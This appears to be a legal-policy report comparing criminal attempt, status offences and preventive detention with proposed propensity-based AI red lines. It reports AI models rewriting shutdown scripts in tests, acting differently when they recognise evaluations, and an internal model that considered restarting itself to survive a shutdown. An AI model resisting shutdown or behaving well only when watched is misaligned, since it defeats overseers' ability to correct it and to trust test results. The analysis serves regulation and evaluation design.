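# How law treats dispositions to act, and what that implies for AI red lines based on propensity

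## Dispositions, capabilities, intentions and acts

Law mostly responds to what people do. A court convicts a thief for taking something and orders a careless driver to pay for hitting someone. But some branches of law respond to what a person or thing is inclined to do. Prosecutors can charge someone with attempting a crime he did not complete. Courts in many countries can hold an offender past the end of a sentence because he seems likely to offend again. The owner of a dog known to bite may face stricter liability for a bite than the owner of a placid one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a state may hold a chemical depends on its purpose for holding it.

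AI regulation now faces a similar choice, because governments and researchers have begun to discuss "red lines" for AI. A red line is a prohibition on an AI use, behaviour or property that is meant to hold without exception, whatever the system's benefits. Such a prohibition could cover what a system can do, what it has done, or what it tends to do. A ban on acts may come too late if the act is bad enough, and a ban on capabilities catches systems that would never misuse them. A ban on tendencies is therefore appealing, but it is much harder to write and enforce. This report examines what the law requires before a tendency can justify intervention, and whether the same requirements would make sense for an AI model, its developer or a state. For each branch of law, it covers how a tendency is defined, what proof is required, how often mistakes are made, and what happens to the person or thing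 concerned.

### What a disposition is

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever touches it. Fragility is a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A full description of a disposition includes its trigger condition (here, a blow) and its manifestation (breaking). Dispositions also vary in strength, so a wine glass may break at a tap that a tumbler survives.

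Everyday words for dispositions tend not to specify the trigger or the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) asks whether twisting and shaking, as well as striking, count as triggers for fragility, and whether the collapse of a house of cards counts as a manifestation. Philosophers therefore usually translate "fragile" into something explicit, such as "disposed to break when struck", before they analyse it. Anyone drafting a rule against "deceptive" AI would need to translate that word in the same way.

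The simplest analysis of dispositions, called the simple conditional analysis, is false, and the counterexamples to it also show how a test of a person or a model can mislead. On this analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck, so we could test whether it is fragile by striking it.

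One kind of counterexample is the fink, a disposition that vanishes when something triggers it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and plans to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is a perfect duplicate of others from the same production line, so it is as fragile as they are, yet it would not break. A fast circuit-breaker does much the same when it cuts the power to a live wire at the first touch. The human equivalent is a violent-tempered man whom the first insult shocks into calm. The AI equivalent would be a service that swaps in a safer model the moment a shutdown test begins. In a reverse fink, the trigger creates the disposition, as when a device makes a dead wire live at the first touch. Testers who retrain a model to bring out a hidden behaviour may create that behaviour in the same way.

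A mask blocks a disposition's manifestation but leaves the disposition in place. Packing material masks a glass's fragility, and a locked cell can mask a man's violence, so his quiet record inside is weak evidence of how he would behave outside. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, commissioned the assessment, while Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. If the guardrails sit outside the model, they mask most of its tendency without removing it. This matters for an open-weight model because users can download it and run it without them.

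A mimic shows the manifestation of a disposition without having the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it breaks when struck if a man who hates styrofoam hears the blow and tears the dish apart. Someone who commits an offence only because an undercover officer wore down his refusals is a similar mimic. An AI model might be one too. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) looked at misbehaviour in tests that might be attributed to scheming, meaning strategic deception by the model. A scheming model that suspects a test should behave well. The models in the study still suspected a test when told they were in real use, yet they misbehaved, so scheming alone could not explain the results. The study's alternative explanation is that the models were conforming to what they thought safety researchers expected, and experiments on their internal activations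 gave this some support.

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, is harder to classify. If a model behaves well because it has spotted the test, this could be a mask, but it is not a fink in Lewis's sense, because the model's parameters have not changed. Alternatively, if the trigger condition is a shutdown the model believes is real, the test may never have supplied it. Concordia AI often saw evaluation awareness on its shutdown-resistance benchmark and advises caution in interpreting the results. As an estimate of how the model acts in ordinary use, 40 percent could be too low if the model behaved better because it was being tested, or too high if it did what it thought the testers wanted.

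Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a system's behavior under sampled conditions underdetermines the disposition behind it. The same compliant answer can come from a stable grasp of the relevant value, a habit tied to the cues of a test, or a deceptive policy.

Philosophers have tried several repairs. Lewis appeals to the inner basis of the disposition. For him, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that, if the glass were struck and kept the property for long enough, would join with the blow to cause the breaking. This deals with the sorcerer, but not obviously with the packing, since a packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen keep the simple analysis and adjust the trigger condition. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, rather than simply when struck.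 David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion, so that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in enough of the possible C-cases. This explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, but it requires a way to count and weigh the cases, and nobody quite knows how to do that. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concluded that no conditional account yet handled all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

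A legislator probably does not have to wait for philosophers to agree on an analysis of dispositions. Even Lewis grants that the simple conditional holds as a rough generalisation, because most fragile things do break when struck. But a rule must specify which conditions count, and that includes deciding what belongs to the thing itself. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) identifies a language model with its core mathematical function and treats filters, hidden prompts and other scaffolding as background conditions. On that definition, DeepSeek's figures of 40 and 12 percent belong to one model in two settings. If a regulator counts the guardrails as part of the system, the figures belong to two systems, and the regulator might ban only one of them.

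### Five claims about an off-switch

Suppose a company runs an AI model as an agent on its servers, with a script as the off-switch. People who worry about this model may be making any of five claims.

The weakest claim is that the model *can* disable the switch, which is a claim about capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Testers look for a capability by telling the model to do the task and giving it as much help as possible. Having a capability is different from having the opportunity to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares a tennis player on court with an equally good one who is miles away without a racket. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability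 to do it now. Similarly, a capable model without permission to edit the script has only the general ability to disable the switch.

The claim that a system *tends to* disable the switch is about its propensity, a disposition that comes in degrees. Propensity is how often the system does something under stated conditions when it is able to do it. A system can easily be capable of something without having a propensity to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is fully able to assign staff to tasks well but does it badly because it is biased towards one gender or age group.

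It is a stronger claim that the model intends to disable the switch, meaning that it *aims to* do so. In law, a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about and, in some legal systems, also if they act knowing that it is practically certain. A model that clears out old files and deletes the stop script among them has disabled its off-switch without aiming to. Whether a model can have aims at all depends partly on what an aim is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one family of theories in which desiring something just is having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. If that is right, an aim consists of tendencies, but the rate at which a model disables the switch would not be enough to establish one. Better evidence would be that the model changes the file permissions when it cannot edit the script, and leaves everything alone once the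 operators cancel the shutdown. Concordia AI reports that the model rewrote scripts "to avoid being shut down". That phrase explains the rewriting as well as reporting it, and the explanation needs evidence beyond the number of rewrites.

The claim that the model *did* disable the switch is about an act, and server logs may settle it. One act proves that the model was able to do it at least once, but only in the sense that anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six. It is little evidence of how often the model would do it again. A model can also consider an act without performing it. According to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by OpenAI, an internal model learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself but dropped the plan. It then saved handover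 notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this did not yet amount to misalignment, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

Finally, someone may say that the model *might* disable its switch, with some probability and some resulting harm. This is a claim about risk, which depends on much besides the model. A propensity of one in 10,000 produces about a hundred incidents if operators attempt a million shutdowns, and none if the model never leaves a sealed test machine. Concordia AI warns against a related mistake, which is to infer low risk from low capability. DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the strongest systems, but its safeguards failed under deliberate attack.

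Of the five claims, the propensity claim is the easiest to make empty. "This model tends to disable its off-switch" rules out almost nothing unless it states the trigger condition and the rate. Suppose a model disables the switch in 2 percent of runs when its instructions say to allow shutdown, and in 60 percent when they don't mention it. A test with equal numbers of both cases gives an overall rate of 31 percent, while a test with nine runs with the instruction for every run without it gives about 8 percent. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing propensity scores for reducing behaviour to one number that changes with the mix of situations in the benchmark. Instructions can also change a model's behaviour a great deal, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses them deliberately to move a model up and down a propensity scale. A more checkable claim would be that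 when operators start the stop script during an unfinished task, and the model can edit the script and has no instruction about shutdown, it edits the script in 60 runs out of 100.

### How sure, and for what purpose

The standard of proof is how sure a court must be before it makes a finding. Most civil claims require only the balance of probabilities, so the claimant wins if her version is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a more demanding, mainly American standard for civil cases in which a person has a great deal to lose, such as hearings on whether to confine someone in a psychiatric hospital. Common-law courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction, and they generally decline to express that standard as a probability.

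The law has several standards of proof because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that a wrong finding against someone is *n* times as bad as a wrong finding in their favour, and that the accusation is true with probability *p*. Finding against them has an expected harm of *n*(1 − *p*), and finding in their favour has an expected harm of *p*. The first is smaller only when *p* is greater than *n*/(*n* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the balance of probabilities. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer, and a ratio of ten puts the threshold at about 91 percent. This is a model of the standards rather than a description of how juries think, but it shows why the consequence of a finding should affect the proof required for it.

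A rule about tendencies needs one threshold for how often a model does something and another for how certain the tribunal must be of that rate. The two are easy to confuse. A tribunal could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that one model sabotages its off-switch in at least one run out of a hundred, and think it barely more likely than not that another does so in nearly every run. Running the test more often narrows the statistical uncertainty about the rate, but it doesn't correct for finks, masks or mimics. If the model recognises the test, ten thousand runs all share the same flaw.

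The purpose of a legal finding also matters, even when the disposition is the same. If a driver is prone to seizures, the licensing authority can take away his licence to prevent a crash, without blaming him, and return it when the danger has passed. If he keeps driving despite knowing of his condition, a prosecutor may seek to punish him, which requires blame and proof beyond reasonable doubt. If he hits a pedestrian, she can sue him for compensation, normally on the balance of probabilities.

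For AI, withdrawing or retraining a model would be prevention, fining its developer would be punishment, and paying the people it harmed would be compensation. A red line based on propensity is meant to be preventive, stopping a system before it acts. But prohibitions usually carry penalties, and penalties have to meet the legal requirements for punishment. Those requirements are strictest in criminal law, which has long resisted punishing anyone for a tendency alone.

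## Status, preparation and attempt in criminal law

A criminal court generally cannot punish someone for having a bad character, a criminal urge or a plan that exists only in his mind. The prosecution must prove that he did something. Lawyers call the conduct part of a crime the *actus reus* and the mental part the *mens rea*. Legal systems differ on how small the act can be and how long before the harm it can occur.

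### Punishing a condition

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Robinson v. California* (1962). California had made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer saw scars and what looked like needle marks on Robinson's arms. Robinson denied ever using drugs and said the marks came from an allergic condition he developed during military service. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him if he had either used narcotics in Los Angeles or been addicted while he was there. They found him guilty without specifying which of the two they believed he had done or been.

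The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Justice Stewart wrote that ninety days in jail is not cruel in itself, but that even one day would be cruel for the "crime" of having a common cold. California's lawyers accepted that addiction was an illness, and people can become addicted innocently, through a prescription or before birth.

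The trial judge had defined "addicted" as "strongly disposed to some taste or practice or habituated", so the jury may have convicted Robinson only of a disposition. Justice Harlan objected in a concurring opinion that addiction alone was no more than "a compelling propensity to use narcotics", and that the jury instruction therefore allowed punishment for a bare desire. His objection does not automatically apply to AI models, because he used "propensity" to mean a craving, which a model's propensity need not involve.

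After *Robinson*, states could still punish addicts for buying or possessing drugs, and could force them into treatment, including by locking them up. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought this made the ruling a matter of labels. California already had a civil procedure for confining addicts who had lost self-control, for between three months and two years, and he could not see why a shorter stay in the county jail was unconstitutional. Justice Douglas replied that it was wrong to convict a sick person of a crime, with the stigma that follows, but that the state could confine addicts for treatment or public safety.

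In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend the *Robinson* rule. Texas had convicted Powell, a chronic alcoholic, of being drunk in public, and he argued that his drunkenness was a symptom of his disease. Justice Marshall, writing for four of the five, wrote that *Robinson* protects people only from punishment for a "mere status", and that Powell had done something society has an interest in preventing. Justice White supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He doubted that a state could punish someone for giving in to an irresistible urge to drink, but he saw no evidence that Powell had been unable to stay off the street. White wrote that a state could likewise convict a person with smallpox for going out in public but not for being ill, and could punish an epileptic for driving but not for having epilepsy.

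Justice Black's concurrence in *Powell* explains why the law requires an act even for crimes that depend heavily on propensity, such as attempt and conspiracy. Evidence of propensity is relatively unreliable and hard for a defendant to rebut. Without any conduct, a court also cannot easily tell a daydream from a settled intention, and nearly everyone has had such daydreams. Black cited a leading authority who had found only one case in Anglo-American law of criminal responsibility without an act.

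Most American courts drew from these two cases what the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighth Amendment and Homelessness* (2024) calls a status-conduct distinction, under which a state may punish people for what they do but not merely for what they are. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024) showed how little this distinction can protect people. Grants Pass, an Oregon city with about 600 homeless people, banned camping on public property, punishable by fines and eventually up to 30 days in jail. Lower courts had blocked the ban because the city had too few shelter beds. The Supreme Court allowed it, reasoning that the ban covered an action and applied equally to a homeless person, a backpacker and a protesting student. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that people without homes have to sleep somewhere, so punishing them for sleeping outside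 punishes them for being homeless.

The decision did not overrule *Robinson*, as the ABA Journal noted, but Street Roots, an Oregon newspaper, reported that Justice Thomas's concurrence left room for future challenges. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, reads *Robinson* as a rule against punishment out of proportion to blame, under which even a small fine may be too much for someone who had nowhere else to sleep. On the majority's reading, a legislature can often avoid the rule by banning an act that anyone with the condition will inevitably perform. An AI law could do the same by banning the "operation" of a model with a forbidden tendency. Such a law would formally ban conduct, but the model's tendency alone would determine whether operating it was illegal.

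### Crimes that are complete before the harm

Inchoate offences let the police and courts step in before the harm occurs. A hypothetical in Open Casebook's *Inchoate Offenses*, an American teaching text, is useful for comparing them. Two people agree to commit an armed bank robbery. On the first day the bank is too crowded, so they postpone it. The next day they wait outside in their car, talk it over and decide to change their ways. They are about to drive off when the FBI arrests them.

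If one of them had urged the other to join in, that alone could be solicitation, even if the other person refused. English law has replaced this offence with statutory offences of encouraging or assisting crime. Once the two agree to commit the crime, the agreement alone is conspiracy in England. Many American statutes also require an overt act by one of the conspirators, but a phone call can be enough. The usual justification for punishing conspiracy is that people who have made a pact are less likely to back out, and that a group can do more damage than one person.

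They may also be guilty of a possession offence for having the gun. Some possession offences require only that a person knowingly has a forbidden thing, while others also require a purpose. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for example, makes it an offence to possess a bladed article with intent to use unlawful violence. Possession is an unusual act because the possessor may be sitting still. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template adopted by the Institute in 1962 and partly copied by many states, treats possession as an act if the person knowingly acquired the thing, or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it.

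Attempt is harder, because a court must decide when preparing for a crime becomes trying to commit it. Section 5.01 of the Code requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. vLex's *Model Penal Code* explains that the drafters wanted this test to widen liability. To reduce the risk of convicting innocent people, they also required the step to strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The Code's examples include lying in wait and scouting the scene. Under this test, the two robbers had probably committed an attempt by the time they reached the bank on the first day.

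In England, under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person commits an attempt only if they intend the offence and do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to it. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. He said he had given up the idea. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery, largely because he had never got inside. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man with no connection to a school entered its grounds and left behind a rucksack containing a large knife, rope and masking tape. The court did not doubt his intention, but it quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. By contrast, in *R v Jones* (1990), the court upheld the attempted murder conviction of a man who climbed into his victim's car and pointed a loaded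 shotgun at him, even though he still had to release the safety catch.

In older American cases, courts looked at how close the defendant came to success. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll. Police arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court praised the police but reversed Rizzo's conviction, because the men had not found their target and so had not come dangerously close to robbing him.

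Applied to one armed bank robber, the tests come out roughly as follows.

| What the robber has done | Substantial step | More than merely preparatory | Dangerous proximity (*Rizzo*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the bank's guards and exits | Possibly an attempt | No attempt | No attempt |
| Waited outside with a gun | Probably an attempt | Probably no attempt | Doubtful |
| Walked in and approached the cashier | Attempt | Probably an attempt | Probably an attempt |
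| Pointed the gun and demanded money | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |

The later the law says an attempt begins, the harder it is for police to decide when to intervene. In *Campbell*, they had to either let an apparently armed man walk in among the customers or stop him at the door and lose the attempt charge.

Section 5 of the UK Terrorism Act 2006 extends criminal liability for terrorism to preparation. A person who intends to commit an act of terrorism, or to help someone else commit one, is guilty if he engages in "any conduct in preparation" for it, whether or not he has chosen a target. The maximum sentence is life, even if the plans are not fully formed, according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*. Buying a rucksack or looking up train times could be enough, so the prosecution's case may rest almost entirely on intent.

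The offence does not cover people who plan a massacre for reasons other than terrorism. After Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, the government asked its terrorism law reviewer, Jonathan Hall, to look at the gap. Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, considered the definition of terrorism wide enough and proposed a separate offence rather than widening it. According to Hello Rayo's *New offence over planning mass killings recommended following Southport murders*, the new offence would cover anyone who intends to kill two or more people and makes any preparation to do so, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The National's *Britain's terror watchdog wants new law to cover loners planning mass killings* (2025) quotes Hall as saying that the gap for lone planners was "real and not theoretical".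 The gap exists because someone who plans alone has nobody to conspire with, and after *Campbell* and *Geddes* an attempt may begin only when he is at the door of the place he means to attack. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, promised to close the gap.

Laws that require only a very slight act can go wrong. Besides defining attempt, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 repealed the parts of the Vagrancy Act 1824 on "suspected persons and reputed thieves". Police had used these "sus" laws to arrest people for loitering with intent to commit a crime, and critics complained that they were used mainly against young black men. The offence did require conduct, but officers could find people hanging about in the street almost anywhere.

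### Impossible and abandoned attempts

Under the 1981 Act, a person may be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible, and the court assesses his intention on the facts as he believed them to be. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), customs officers caught a man with a suitcase that he believed contained illegal drugs, probably heroin or cannabis. It contained harmless vegetable matter. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld his conviction for attempting to deal with a prohibited drug and overruled its own decision from a year earlier. However, someone who smuggles in a legal product in the belief that it is banned is not guilty of an attempt, because the offence he has in mind does not exist.

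Safety tests of AI models usually have the structure of *Shivpuri*. If testers put a model in a sealed environment and announce a shutdown, the script it rewrites controls nothing, just as the suitcase contained no drugs. That does not make the result worthless. If the model treated the shutdown as real, what it did is good evidence of what it would do in a real one. But if it recognised the test, then on the facts as it took them to be there was no shutdown to resist. The logs could look the same in both cases, so a rule based on such tests needs some evidence of what the model took its situation to be. Lawyers can usually ask the defendant, or work it out from how he behaved. With models this is still difficult. (Whether officials may set up such a temptation in the first place is a question about entrapment.)

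Legal systems differ on whether a person who starts a crime and then abandons it is still liable. English law gives him no defence once his conduct has become an attempt, although a judge may give him a lighter sentence. Under the Model Penal Code he escapes liability if he gives up his purpose completely and voluntarily. Postponing the crime until a better time does not count, and neither does giving up because he thinks the police are near. In the casebook example, the robbers' first retreat was only a postponement. Their second looks like a genuine abandonment, unless they left because they had noticed the FBI.

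OpenAI's internal model considered setting up a job to restart itself, then dropped the idea without taking any step towards it. Under any of the attempt tests, there would be no attempt for it to abandon.

### The dangerous person or the wrongful act

According to vLex, the Model Penal Code starts from the premise that someone who takes a substantial step towards a crime is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if he is far from finishing and nobody has been hurt. Much of the Code follows from this. It grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crime, since someone who shoots and misses may be as dangerous as someone who hits. It allows conviction for attempts that could not have succeeded, but not for attempts that the person sincerely gave up. A judge may also reduce or dismiss a charge when neither the person nor the conduct is a danger to anyone.

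The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Criminal Attempts* (1996), argued that courts should punish people for what they do rather than for how dangerous they are. On his account, even a failed attempt is a wrong because it is a kind of attack on someone. A person who is still preparing has not begun the attack, and if the state punishes him for what he will probably do next, it treats his decision as already made. This gives some support to the result in *Geddes*, which is very hard to defend if the law's purpose is to deal with dangerous people.

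Gideon Yaffe, in *Attempts* (2010), also rejects dangerousness as the basis of liability, but sets different limits on it. He holds that someone who attempts a crime is guided by an intention that commits him to every element of it, and that if the state may criminalise an act, it may also criminalise trying to do it. A hopelessly incompetent poisoner is guilty on this view because he was trying, even if his victim was never in danger.

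A red line based on propensity has much more in common with the Code's account than with Duff's or Yaffe's. But if the ground for punishment is that someone is dangerous, as on the Code's account, his act is only evidence of the danger, and better evidence could in principle replace it. This is alarming when applied to people, because it leads towards locking them up on the basis of a questionnaire or a brain scan, though it is less obviously alarming when applied to software.

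### Could an AI system attempt anything?

Nobody can attempt a crime by accident, so a rule against AI "attempts" would need intent or a substitute for it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) takes its definition of intent from Duff: a person acts with the intention of producing a result if he wants it, believes that his act might produce it, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. Ashton and Franklin conclude that even a simple system that learns by trial and error and then looks up what to do in each situation can have intent. They also argue on practical grounds that some wrongs, such as deception, are partly defined by intent, and that laws against them are unenforceable if courts refuse to look for intent in an algorithm. The belief condition is the weakest part of their argument, because a system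 with no model of the world may repeat whatever earned a reward without representing the result. Ashton and Franklin accept that explaining intent does require such a model.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a way to score a system's behaviour without deciding whether machines have minds. They rate the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), commitment over time and coherence, and then average the scores. A hypothetical contract-drafting assistant gets about 3.0, which falls in the second-highest of five levels, and they suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses. They have not yet tested the scheme on real systems, and they warn that a system might fake its behaviour during the evaluation. Averaging can also hide a complete lack of volition. A system that scored 0 on volition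 and 4 on everything else would get 3.2 and rank alongside the contract assistant. More importantly for attempt, the score measures how far a system pursues goals in general, whereas a court would need to know whether it was pursuing a particular forbidden result.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, but only to trace fault to the people who built, deployed or used it. They give the AI system no legal personality or liability. This fits existing law better, although a goal that emerged unexpectedly in training may be little evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

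*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) sets out the main legal objection, that an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find it has organised an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so perhaps nobody is guilty. If the user had wanted the scheme, the doctrine of innocent agency would apply, because a person who commits a crime through someone unaware of it is guilty as if he had done it himself. The doctrine does not apply when no human had the intent. Krook proposes putting more liability on people and companies, in some cases without proof of fault. He considers making AI systems criminally responsible but finds the idea impractical.

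Another objection is that looking for hidden intent is a mistake. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that intent is hard even to define in terms of a model's weights, and that courts often judge people by how a reasonable observer would understand their words and actions. In contract law, for example, a man who makes an offer as a joke may have to honour it if the other party reasonably took it seriously. This protects people who rely on what others say. Someone on trial for attempt, however, faces punishment for what he meant to do, which a reasonable observer can get wrong. The reasonable-observer standard looks more suitable for a rule that restricts a model than for one that condemns anybody.

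### Do the reasons for requiring an act apply to AI?

Someone defending a red line on propensity against the criminal law's insistence on an act could argue as follows.

1. Criminal law requires an act because punishing a bare tendency would deny people the chance to change their minds, give them no fair notice, rely on weak proof and punish them for their thoughts.
2. Where a reason does not apply, it is no reason to wait for an act.
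3. A red line restricts a model, but it binds a developer or a state, which pays any penalty.
4. The chance to change one's mind and the freedom to think are protections for persons, so they do not require anyone to wait for the model to act.
5. Fair notice and sound proof protect whoever pays the penalty, so developers and states keep those protections.
6. A regulator may therefore restrict a model because of its propensity, but may penalise a developer or state only for something it did or failed to do.

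The conclusion seems broadly right to the extent that the premises hold, and some hold better than others.

**Changing one's mind.** If the law punished people as soon as they formed a plan, they would have less reason to drop it. Duff would add that such a law fails to respect them as people who can still choose. Neither point has much force for a model. A model may start on something and then stop, but testers who count completed behaviour will already have recorded that run as harmless. The developer is different because it can still retrain, restrict or shelve the model. A rule that made the developer liable as soon as a test went badly would penalise it before it could respond and give it a reason not to test. Something like the Code's renunciation defence makes sense here. A developer that reported the problem and withdrew the model within a short period would be safe from penalty.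 The period would have to be very short, or absent, if the model could do serious damage in the meantime.

**Punishing thoughts.** Taking a model out of service does not punish it, unless models turn out to have interests that count morally. Reading its internal activations does not invade anyone's privacy the way reading a suspect's diary does. But Justice Black's worry that daydreams are hard to tell from fixed intentions still applies in practice. A model that works through a problem in writing may list options it will never take, and a rule that counted every bad option as a breach would flag the models that reason most openly. It would also encourage developers to remove the evidence by training models not to write such options down.

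Red lines based on propensity raise a problem of fair notice, because a developer may not know that its model tends to disable off-switches until someone tests for it. Such a tendency can emerge from training without anyone wanting it. A developer in this position is a little like the addict in *Robinson* who acquired his condition innocently, but if it finds out and releases the model anyway, it is more like White's epileptic. The rule should therefore name things that the developer controls, such as releasing a model without the required tests or keeping it in service after a result above the limit. The Code's approach to possession suggests a similar test, which is whether the developer knew about the tendency for long enough to do something about it. Regulators may want strict liability for the worst dangers, but even then the developer would need to know beforehand which conduct exposes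 it to a penalty.

States also need notice of what they must do. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation through an act or omission attributable to it, and proof of fault is usually unnecessary unless the obligation itself requires it. A private company's release of a model is not normally an act of the state, so a treaty would have to say what the state must do about such companies, such as require tests or halt deployments. Otherwise, it may be unclear whether the state has breached anything.

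Black thought evidence of propensity unreliable and hard to rebut. Rebuttal is easier for a model than for a person, because testers can run the same model thousands of times under the same conditions, and the developer can repeat the test if it has the materials. Nobody could have done that with Robinson. But repeating the test does not make the evidence reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. A tribunal would still want evidence of an act in ordinary use where there is any, since this shows at least that the behaviour occurs outside the test. It cannot insist on such evidence if the harm could be catastrophic.

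Clark's dissent points to a weakness in the distinction between restricting a model and penalising its developer. Withdrawing a leading model could cost its developer far more than a fine, just as civil confinement could hold an addict for longer than a jail sentence. Calling the withdrawal preventive does not reduce the loss, so the developer should still get a hearing and a chance to challenge the tests. But the majority in *Robinson* accepted that a state may confine people it has no right to convict. If that is acceptable for human beings, it is hard to see why a regulator should have to wait for a crime before switching off a program.

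## Dangerousness: detaining people on a prediction

Preventive detention is confinement for what someone is likely to do rather than for what he has done. Courts use it for some people with severe mental illness, some defendants awaiting trial and some offenders who have finished their sentences. The judge or jury must first find that the person is dangerous, meaning likely enough to do serious harm to justify restricting him. No other branch of law acts so openly on a tendency. Researchers have spent more than fifty years checking how often these predictions come true.

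### What American courts require

Leroy Hendricks had a long history of molesting children and was due to be released from prison when Kansas applied to keep him confined. A new statute allowed the state to confine anyone charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence indefinitely if a "mental abnormality" or "personality disorder" made them likely to commit more. Hendricks testified that he could not control the urge when he was under stress, and that only his death would guarantee that he never molested a child again. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his confinement 5–4 in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). The majority classed it as civil rather than criminal, so the constitutional bans on retroactive punishment and on punishing someone twice did not apply.

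In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the three conditions it had applied to Hendricks. The state must follow proper procedures and standards of evidence, show that the person is a danger to himself or others, and prove some additional factor, such as a mental illness or abnormality. Because of the third condition, a prediction of danger is never enough by itself.

*Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) shows why the Court requires the additional factor. Terry Foucha was found not guilty by reason of insanity after he broke into a house and fired a gun. He recovered from what was probably a drug-induced psychosis, and doctors then found no mental illness. But they thought he had an antisocial personality and would not vouch that he was safe to release, and he had got into fights at the hospital. Louisiana law kept him there until he could prove that he was not dangerous. The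 U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may confine someone in his position only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice White warned that Louisiana's reasoning would also let a state hold any convict with a personality disorder after his sentence ended.

Five years later, in *Hendricks*, the Court allowed something quite close to that. *A population at risk* (2002), a comment in the California Law Review, objects that the decision replaced "mental illness" with the much broader "mental abnormality" without tightening the dangerousness requirement to compensate. *Crane* restored part of the limit. Kansas argued that it did not have to prove anything about Crane's self-control, while Crane argued that it had to prove he had none. As FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane* explains, seven justices took a position in between and required proof of "serious difficulty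 in controlling behavior". The difficulty must be great enough to distinguish the person from an ordinary repeat offender, whom the state can deal with by prosecution.

The standard of proof comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which a mother had asked a court to commit her son to a psychiatric hospital. The Supreme Court held that taking away someone's liberty indefinitely requires at least clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. It did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because wrongly releasing a sick person is also bad for him, which is not true of wrongly acquitting a criminal. Another reason was that psychiatry is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. This second reason is odd, since unreliable evidence usually calls for more caution. The Court was relying partly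 on doctors and relatives to notice mistaken commitments and get them corrected.

Kansas goes further than *Addington* and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. But its statute now defines "likely" to mean that the person's propensity to commit sexual violence is "of such a degree as to pose a menace" to others, without giving a figure. Jurors can therefore be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a man's propensity is high enough without agreeing on, or even discussing, whether that means 20 percent or 80 percent.

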